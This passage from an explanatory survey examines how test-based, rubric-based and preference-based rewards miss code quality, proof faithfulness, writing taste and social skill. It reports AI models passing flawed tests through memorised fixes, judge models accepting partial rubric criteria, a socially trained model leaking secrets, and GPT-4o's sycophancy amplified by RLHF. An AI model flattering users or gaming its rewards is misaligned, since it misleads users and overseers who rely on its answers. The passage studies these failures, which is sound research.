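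Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concluded that, even allowing for this inconsistency, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

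The calculation assumes that a maintainer would also reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected an acceptable change.

Some of the refused changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and a reward based on better tests could have caught them. Others worked, but their code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and no test of the program's behaviour would have rejected them. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the pass rate barely rose, but many solutions that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

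If developers were training models on tests at the expense of everything else, the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance should grow over time. METR estimates that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the evidence is weak. When the estimate includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

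METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the change after a review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style faults. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The review also differed from a normal one, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

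### Two benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI found further trouble among changes that tests rejected, whereas the maintainers had refused changes that passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the set.

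In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests for the code-checking tool pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that nobody had asked for. A task for the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

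These percentages apply to problems that a strong model often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. That selection may also explain why METR, which didn't look only at such problems, found so few good changes among the failures.

Unfair tests also favor models that have memorized the fix. A solution to one task in Django, a web framework, passes only if it uses a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model trained on the published fix can pass such a task, while a competent programmer who reads only the description would fail. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

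OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months when OpenAI audited the tasks for *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named thin test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. According to OpenAI, some tests were too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not as a standard for every correct solution.

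### Writing a maintainer's standards down

The coding company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. Maintainers of well-known projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into criteria that a program or a language model can apply (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
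|---|---|
| The change works | Runs tests, sometimes after a language model adapts them to the solution's own names |
| Nothing else breaks | Runs the project's build and style checks |
| The new tests are useful | Runs them on the old, faulty code, where they must fail |
| The change stays within its task | Limits the files and number of lines it may touch |
| The code fits the project | Has a language model read it against a written criterion |

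Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one would be enough to stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

One task requires a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of long warnings and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text as with the maintainer's version. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scored 0 although it behaved correctly.

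Version 2.0, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), many of its criteria concern thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring function, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The open-weight model Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the highest in its comparison.

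At a score of 49.1%, at least 49.1% of the changes must clear every blocker, and probably more do, because a change that clears them all can still lose points for style. The score therefore doesn't measure how many changes maintainers would merge. The criteria also reflect the standards of the people who wrote them. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blockers.

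### The theorem that Lean checks

A proof that passes Lean's check can still prove the wrong theorem if the formal statement doesn't match the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a standard theorem as an example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the function gives the height along a path that includes both of its ends, the theorem means that the path has a highest point.

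Lean accepts all three of these versions as well-formed statements:

- If the path contains at least one point, it has a point x such that no point y is higher than x.
- The path has a point x such that no point y is higher than x.
- If the path contains at least one point, then for every point y there is a point x at least as high as y.

Only the first states the theorem. The second is false because it also covers an empty path, which has no points and so no highest one. The English sentence doesn't exclude the empty path either, but mathematicians understand that it is excluded. The third is trivial because x can be y itself. A policy in training would receive a reward of 0 on the second version however good it was at the subject, and 1 on the third for a one-line proof.

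These two faults are fairly easy to find, because one statement has no proof and the other has a suspiciously short one. A mismatch between two true statements is harder to find. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) discusses a competition question about a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. The second term is 2 and the fourth is 6, and the solver must pick a possible first term from five options. The ratio must be √3 or −√3, so the first term is 2 ÷ √3 or −2 ÷ √3, and only the negative value is among the options. The Lean version instead required a proof that the first term is one of those two values, which is provable but answers a different question. The benchmark's editors made two corrected versions, one of which restores the multiple choice.

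Requiring a translation to compile can introduce errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 2% of 1,038 correct steps but 18% of 117 incorrect ones. Typically, the student had made a slip such as omitting a transpose, which left two matrices with sizes that can't be multiplied. A faithful translation wouldn't compile, so the system revised it until it did, which corrected the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve such mistakes.

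There also isn't always one right translation to compare with, because a statement may have several faithful versions, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) points out. The paper collected 227 statements from university textbooks to test translation into Lean, and it flags 18 of them as false in the textbook itself or missing context. For those 18, a translator has to decide whether to translate the statement as written or as its author presumably meant it.

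Even a perfect translation of a written problem can miss the intended problem if the written version already misses it. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a Lean proof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. Such a fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down.

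The institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system settled the two that amount to a disproof. Those two allow an outside force, while the two that assert the flow stays smooth assume there is none. The proof therefore leaves open whether a flow can stop being smooth without an outside force. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean can confirm that the proof meets the written terms, but mathematicians have to decide whether those terms capture the question they cared about.

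### Is a solved problem the goal?

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

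The signatories argue that the proxy used to work because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies can now produce solutions much faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them, and the signatories fear that companies competing to solve famous problems will damage the field that turns solutions into ideas. Even if every proof is correct, this is a case of optimisation making a proxy score a worse measure of the judgement behind it. Collas (2026) had made a similar point in August, describing human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs as its residue.

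In October, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate optimal solutions, along with a version in Lean. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, credited the proof with a completely new construction. According to a Chinese news report, *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* (吕, 2026), she also found the papers full of baffling constructions, vague steps and puzzling references. The new idea may be valuable, but readers will have to work to extract it from the papers. A reward for a checked proof would be the same whether the explanation was excellent or poor.

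Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, to those who want understanding and treat problems as the means. Gowers counts himself among the problem-solvers and doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. His objection concerns what a score for mathematics ought to measure, which is a more basic question than how to measure it.

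In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand. He thinks a machine's formally verified proof adds to the results they can use. This is a good argument for anyone who needs to know that a theorem is true, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, but it is weaker for someone who hopes to reuse the method of proof on another problem.

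M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but objects that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He argues that it would be strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The diagnosis still holds, but it also applies to people, who were responding to a proxy too.

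The argument continued after OpenAI's October release. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. 吕 reports that the mathematician Bryna Kra took a milder view. She said AI could help with problems that were out of reach, but companies should publish in a form others can check, understand and build on.

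### What a better checker could cover

Automated checks can catch many of these omissions once somebody has noticed them. The patch that subtracts one delivery fee would fail a test that corrects the customer's address twice. A program can confirm that a model's new tests fail on the old code, and a search for a one-line proof would expose the trivial version of the maximum theorem. Proof search alone wouldn't reveal the mismatch in the geometric sequence question, because both statements are true and provable. A person, or a language model acting as a judge, has to compare the Lean version with the English one.

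Code quality lies in between. Before Claude Opus 4.8 split its warnings between two outputs, a maintainer could have written a test for that fault only by foreseeing it. Now that someone has described the fault, a language model or even a simple text search can look for it in every later solution. People then have to apply their judgement once per task instead of once per answer, which saves a lot of work but not enough for training at scale. At 40 hours per task, writing such criteria for the 144,000 questions in *DeepSeekMath* would take 5.76 million hours, or about 2,900 years of full-time work.

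Asking maintainers to judge every answer would cost even more, and the rewards would be noisy. If all 47 human changes in METR's study deserved to be merged, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them, about three times the rule checker's false-negative rate on MATH-500. But maintainers would catch faults that nobody had thought to list.

Understanding is the hardest omission to fix, because it depends on the reader as well as the proof. An argument that enlightens a specialist may be useless to a graduate student. A developer could measure understanding more directly than Lean can by asking readers to study the proof and then apply its method to a new problem. But the result would depend on who the readers were and how long they had, and the proof would be new to each reader only once.

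## What does a score miss in tone, writing and social skill?

How good a condolence message is depends on its reader, even more than how good a proof is. Mentioning the dead father by name may comfort a daughter who was close to him and hurt one who hadn't spoken to him for years, but a reward model has to give the message one score.

Good qualities can also conflict. A manager who softens every criticism of an employee's report spares the writer's feelings but leaves the faults in the report. The right balance between candour and kindness depends on the writer, the deadline and what went wrong last time. A good judge weighs these in each case, while a reward model applies trade-offs it learned from earlier choices, mostly about other people and other reports.

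Some of a reply's value appears only later. The offer to take over Thursday's meeting is kind only if the user turns up. In a negotiation, an early concession can look weak until the other side makes one in return. A maths answer, by contrast, is right or wrong as soon as the model writes it.

Scores might still work well enough on average, and researchers have measured how well they do.

### Picking the better text

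In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of texts that were meant to differ in quality but not in correctness. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from poems to product reviews and eulogies. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

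Four reward models that output a single score picked the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen judge models averaged 53.9%, and chance would give 50%. Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate any reward model can be, but it explains little of the low accuracy here, because the researchers dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

Individual models differ more than the averages suggest. Guessing would pick the annotators' favourite in about 50% of pairs. The scalar reward model RM-Mistral-7B picked it in 62.6% of the English pairs, far more than luck would produce over 1,200 comparisons. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge model, picked it in only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs. That is also too far from 50% to be luck, so o3 must have tended to pick the texts that annotators marked down. Training a policy on those choices would make its writing worse by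 the annotators' standards.

The paper's English results for Skywork-Gemma-2-27B and for AceMath-7B, a reward model built for mathematics, are identical in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out both raises the scalar average only to 54.7%. The claim that accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres is even weaker, because both extremes come from a single genre, Chinese poetry, where the percentages are consistent with two and nine correct choices out of 11.

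The pairs differ in length and basic quality as well as taste. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians, 962 and 792, are closer. Rejected Chinese texts scored 1.1 on average, and under the annotators' guidelines a score of 1 means significant issues, such as a rigid template or the wrong language. The test was therefore probably easier than its description suggests, which makes the low scores on it more damaging.

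The paper's most encouraging result is the 81.8% accuracy that the abstract reports for reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. Only one of these models, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored that high, and only on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of this type scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The average of all six results is 64.6%. Judge models designed to reason at length did no better than other judge models, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the higher score.

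### Learning one community's taste

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) got much better results from scalar reward models by training them on the kind of writing they would judge. The training material came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories and vote for the ones they like. Of two stories written for the same prompt, the researchers treated the one with more votes as better.

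Votes reflect more than quality, so the researchers filtered the story pairs. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the winner had to lead by a clear margin. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that its lead couldn't come from having more time to collect votes. Since 65% of the remaining winners were longer than the losers, the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. These steps helped more than extra data. A small reward model levelled off at 65% accuracy when trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs that ignored posting time. It reached 70% when the pairs followed the timing rule but weren't balanced for length, though it usually chose the longer story.

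The best scalar reward model, trained on 43,827 pairs, agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge model without such training, agreed on 73%.

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | AI-written, 51 kinds | Short stories by Reddit users |
| Who decided which was better | Three trained annotators | Forum voters |
| Training of the scalar models | On other data | On older stories from the same forum |
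| Scalar models' accuracy | 47–63% | Up to 78% |
| Judge models' accuracy | 42–69% | 58–73% |

The contrast suggests that using a single number was not the main obstacle on WritingPreferenceBench. A scalar score can capture a taste when the reward model is trained on enough examples of it. But the two benchmarks differ in several ways, and neither team trained a scalar model on preferences like those in WritingPreferenceBench, which would have tested this directly.

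The LitBench models also learned a particular taste. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, and many losers felt dry or were hard to follow. The researchers note that Reddit's users are reported to be disproportionately male and educated. A surprise ending may deserve a high score on Reddit, but it would be inappropriate to reward one in a eulogy.

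Even within short fiction, the preferences the reward model had learned carried over poorly to new material. The researchers had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story from each 64. When 46 people in the US and UK compared these, they chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring 41%, a small margin between the two extremes of 64 stories. Part of the drop from 78% may reflect the change of readers, but the stories had also changed from human-written to AI-written, and a policy in training produces only AI-written stories.

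Professional readers seem no easier to predict. Li, Lei and colleagues (*Rewarding Creativity*, 2026) trained a reward model on screenwriters' choices between two continuations of a story, and it agreed with screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs. To teach the model to explain its choices, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse more than 4,000 pairs and kept only those where Gemini chose the screenwriters' favourite regardless of which continuation came first. About 1,400 pairs remained, so Gemini failed this test on roughly two-thirds of the pairs it analysed.

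The team then added pairs that no person had judged, as long as several language models agreed on the winner. This makes it easy to add training data, but it leaves out close calls and mixes the language models' shared taste with the screenwriters'. Li and colleagues argue that a written analysis can explain why one story is better, which a score alone can't do. In the LitBench experiments, though, training a reward model to write out its reasoning before judging lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

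### Scoring a conversation one remark at a time

Conversations are also hard to score because one remark can change what the other person does several turns later. Researchers often study this in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where two language models play characters with private goals. A judge model scores each character on seven dimensions. In one example, Donovan persuades his friend Noah to watch a comedy by offering to buy him bubble tea. Donovan gets 9 out of 10 for reaching his goal, 3 for the friendship (on a scale from −5 to 5), and −1 for money.

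Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, turned such scores into a reward for every remark. They had GPT-4o play both characters in 100 scenarios. After each conversation, GPT-4o scored the outcome and rated how much each remark had contributed to it. If G is the score for the whole conversation and a is the remark's contribution, from 0 to 1, then

reward of the remark = G × a

A remark with a contribution of 0.25 in a conversation that scored 8 therefore earns 2. The researchers calculated this separately for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, rescaled each result to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the three. They then trained a reward model to predict the average from the conversation up to that point, and used its predictions to train a small Qwen model with GRPO.

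The average doesn't show which quality a remark has. Suppose a warm remark gets 0.9 for the relationship, 0.3 for knowledge and 0 for the goal, while a pushy one gets 0, 0.3 and 0.9. Both average 0.4. If the lowest and highest values used for rescaling come from the same conversation, G cancels out, and the best remark in a poor conversation gets the same score as the best remark in a good one.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers trained the same model on different rewards. GPT-4o judged the results on the 14 hardest scenarios:

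| Reward for each remark | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of GPT-4o only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| The whole conversation's goal score | 5.61 | 1.84 | 4.14 |
| Goal score, given to one key remark | 6.64 | 2.74 | 4.93 |
| Goal score, divided among the remarks | 6.74 | 1.82 | 3.83 |
| Goal score × contribution | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
| Relationship score × contribution | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 |
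| Knowledge score × contribution | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 |
| Average of the last three rewards | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 |

Giving every remark the score of the whole conversation made the model worse than using no reinforcement learning, because useless remarks in successful conversations then receive the same reward as decisive ones. Rewarding the relationship alone improved the goal score slightly more than rewarding the goal did. Apparently, the characters played by GPT-4o are easier to persuade when they are getting on well with the speaker, and the same may be true of people.

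The timing of the ratings mattered as much as anything in the table. The trained model scored 7.81 for the goal when GPT-4o rated each remark after the conversation, but only 6.69 when GPT-4o rated it during the conversation, without knowing what came next. This is good evidence that a remark's worth often becomes clear only later. GPT-4o's ratings also matched people's fairly well. On 20 conversations, its correlations with four human annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, while the annotators' correlations with one another ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

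The benefit of averaging the three rewards looks less secure. Doubling the weight of any one of them lowered the goal score from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41. Adding a fourth reward, for believability, lowered it to 6.30, below the score of the model that had only imitated GPT-4o. Doubling a weight changed the score about as much as switching from the goal reward to the average of three did, so part of the gain from averaging may be luck in one training run. Yu and colleagues instead conclude that equal weights are a robust choice.

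### Did people notice the improvement?

The same researchers also had people score 28 conversations per training method, sampled from the 14 hard scenarios. Two of four trained annotators scored each conversation without knowing which method had produced it. The first row below shows SOTOPIA-π, an older method that trains a model on its own best conversations.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score | Gap |
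|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Average of three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

From the first row to the second, GPT-4o's and people's average scores both rose by about 0.4. From the second to the third, GPT-4o's average rose by 0.60, but people's rose by only 0.09.

Yu and colleagues say their gains do not come from reward hacking, because the model also improved when they replaced GPT-4o with four other judge models and when it talked to five different partners. These checks rule out a trick that works on only one judge or one partner, but not a weakness that all language-model judges share, such as a bias toward long answers. The average remark grew from 52 words with the goal reward to 77 with the average of three rewards. The researchers interpret this as richer conversation. They may be right, but people gave little extra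 credit for it.

The model also became worse at keeping secrets. On a scale from −10 to 0, where lower scores mean more serious leaks, its average score across all 90 scenarios fell from −0.06 with the goal reward to −0.61 with the average of three. Secrecy was not part of the reward, and giving away information can help with friendship and shared knowledge. The drop is small, but we should expect this kind of damage when a reward covers three of seven qualities.

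The human scores don't prove reward hacking either. If goal scores typically vary by about 2 points between conversations, the difference between two averages of 28 conversations has a standard error of about 0.5. The measured gain of 0.09 is therefore consistent with a true improvement of 0.6 or with none. The rise of 0.39 that came with the goal reward is also smaller than that error, so these scores don't show whether either gain carried over to people.

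The researchers also report that GPT-4o's scores correlated better with people's after the last step, at 0.866 compared with 0.754. This is compatible with a growing gap, because correlation measures whether the same conversations get relatively high or low scores, regardless of how high the scores are overall. Adding 2 points to every conversation's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Valuing a remark by what it makes possible

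Two later projects try to handle delay and competing goals better. In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that a remark rated after the conversation gets credit only for what actually followed, so a clever proposal gets none if the other person happens to ignore it. They therefore simulate several ways the conversation might continue and average the scores.

The paper divides the credit between remarks using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings. The method removes some remarks, along with the replies to them, simulates the rest of the conversation and records the score. A remark's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which the remarks could be added. In the paper's example with three remarks, the second one adds 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 in the six possible orders, so its value is 5.4 ÷ 6 =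 0.9. It adds less when it comes last because the other remarks have already had some of the same effect.

In another example, Mia wants to finish a video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. Mia's detailed offer to play for five more minutes and then outline the speech gets the highest reward. Her cheerful closing remark gets the lowest, because they have already agreed. The method can be awkward, since removing a remark from the middle of a conversation can leave someone accepting an offer that nobody made, and the simulation has to continue from there.

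Feng and colleagues' comparison of SAVOIR with SOTOPIA-RL doesn't establish that the more elaborate reward, SAVOIR's, works better. On the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, SAVOIR had a goal score of 7.18, against 6.68 for a SOTOPIA-RL model that they retrained on the same hardware. The original SOTOPIA-RL paper reports 7.17. For the full set of scenarios in self-play, they list SOTOPIA-RL with a goal score of 7.80 and an overall average of 3.55, which are exactly the figures the original paper gives for its model before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, that paper reports a goal score of 8.57, higher than SAVOIR's 8.43, although with a different partner.

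Five human annotators rated SAVOIR's remarks 4.06 out of 5 for being strategic, compared with 3.41 for SOTOPIA-RL, and found its division of credit fairer in 67.1% of comparisons. They agreed with each other only moderately. But a remark can be strategic without being kind or honest. The researchers also note that social skill depends on culture, while their tests cover only English conversations.

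*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the conflict between reaching a goal and keeping a friend as the central problem. A reward model scores each remark on six dimensions, such as progress towards the goal and sensitivity to the other person, by writing two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each dimension. The weights change during the conversation, favouring rapport at the start, the goal in the middle and a balance of the two at the end. The final remark also earns a reward for the outcome, and training with PPO passes credit for that outcome back to earlier remarks.

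This raised the same small Qwen model's success rate from 42.3% to 52.3% on one set of scenarios, and its relationship score from 31.1 to 35.8. On the same test, SOTOPIA-RL raised the success rate to 48.6% but lowered the relationship score to 26.0, although it improved both in its own paper. Whether a method raises success but harms relationships seems to depend on who runs the test and which scenarios they use.

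Wang and colleagues compared their judge models' scores with people's on 100 conversations and found correlations of 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. One of their examples suggests what these correlations can miss. Ethan wants his friend Benjamin to play a board game faster, without spoiling the mood. Before training, the model playing Ethan is polite and agreeable, and Benjamin himself suggests a limit of one minute per turn. After training, Ethan proposes a timer, Benjamin suggests ninety seconds, and Ethan holds him to it. The judge model scored the goal 0 in the first conversation and 1 in the second, and gave the friendship the same score in both.

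The researchers say the score was 0 because the solution came from Benjamin. But Ethan wanted a faster game, and the first conversation produced the stricter limit. Many people would think a friend offering the solution unprompted is the best result Ethan could hope for. The score rewarded visible effort, so a policy trained on it will learn to push where patience would have worked as well. The trained models also sometimes give way too easily, which the researchers list as a remaining problem.

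### When agreement passes for good manners

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's opinion when it should disagree. It is partly a failure of tone, because the habits behind it, such as warmth, tact and encouragement, are often what a good judge wants. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. One such signal is a user's thumbs-up, which records that an answer pleased someone at the time, before they had acted on the advice.

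Shapira and colleagues work out how a small bias in such signals grows during training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favors higher rewards, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan and mentions a false belief about tax. The original model goes along with the belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in 80%. If agreeing answers get a reward of 1, corrections get 0 and β is 1, the new share of agreeing answers is

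0.2 × e ÷ (0.2 × e + 0.8) = 0.40

When β is 2, the probability that the model agrees with a false belief is 0.65. The reward model's preference for agreement has not changed, but stronger training has made agreement the usual answer, when before it was the less common one. The effect nearly disappears if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training then multiplies a probability close to zero.

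Average rewards can be falsely reassuring here. Suppose the most charming tenth of the agreeing answers score 3, the other agreeing answers score 0, and every correction scores 0.5. Corrections then have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3. Under weak pressure, with β at 0.1, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. With β at 1, it rises to 31%, because the exponential gives the few charming answers a very large weight.

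The bias comes from the people who compare answers. For the usual Bradley-Terry reward model, what counts is the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so strong preferences can outweigh more numerous weak ones. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is

(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) ÷ 10 = −0.09

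and the reward model favours correction on average. Raters could therefore prefer agreement in most pairings without making the model more sycophantic under weak pressure, provided that they punish the worst cases hard enough.

Raters may favour answers that agree with a mistaken prompt because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it, though ordinary users do rate answers to their own prompts.

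To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong opinion to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

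They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty keeps agreement at its original level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the tax example with β at 1, the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and returns agreement to 20%. They didn't train a model with this penalty, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit errors in the program that detects agreement.

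The remedy also requires someone to know that the belief is false. A tax rule can settle that, but many requests for reassurance have no such rule. If a user writes a curt condolence message to a bereaved colleague and asks whether it sounds kind enough, "yes" may be flattery or an honest opinion, depending on how the colleague is likely to take it. Penalizing every "yes" would teach the model to find fault with good messages.

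## Do rubrics or written feedback restore what one number drops?

A rubric lets people state in advance what a grader should look for. For the condolence message, one criterion could be that the draft claims no memory the user didn't supply, and another that it offers specific help. A judge model marks each criterion separately, so a developer can see which faults lowered a score. But the training program combines the marks into one number before it updates the policy, so the policy gets less information than the developer does.

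### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion has a weight w and a mark c, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, this is the ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

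One of their prompts describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of the amount of a dissolved substance), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm. Suppose answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it, while answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger but shows no calculation.

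| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the values mean severe acidosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't ignore the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

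The example uses the researchers' weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. Answer A earns 2.0 ÷ 5.3, or 0.38, and answer B earns 2.6 ÷ 5.3, or 0.49. Answer B, the safer one, scores higher only if the judge is strict about the fourth criterion, which asks for both the calculation and the reduced dose. A judge that accepts the calculation alone raises answer A, the dangerous one, to 2.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.51, which is above answer B.

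Judge models often award a mark when a response meets only part of a criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 marks that judges had awarded during training and that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 32.9% of these cases, the criterion required two things and the judge had accepted just one.

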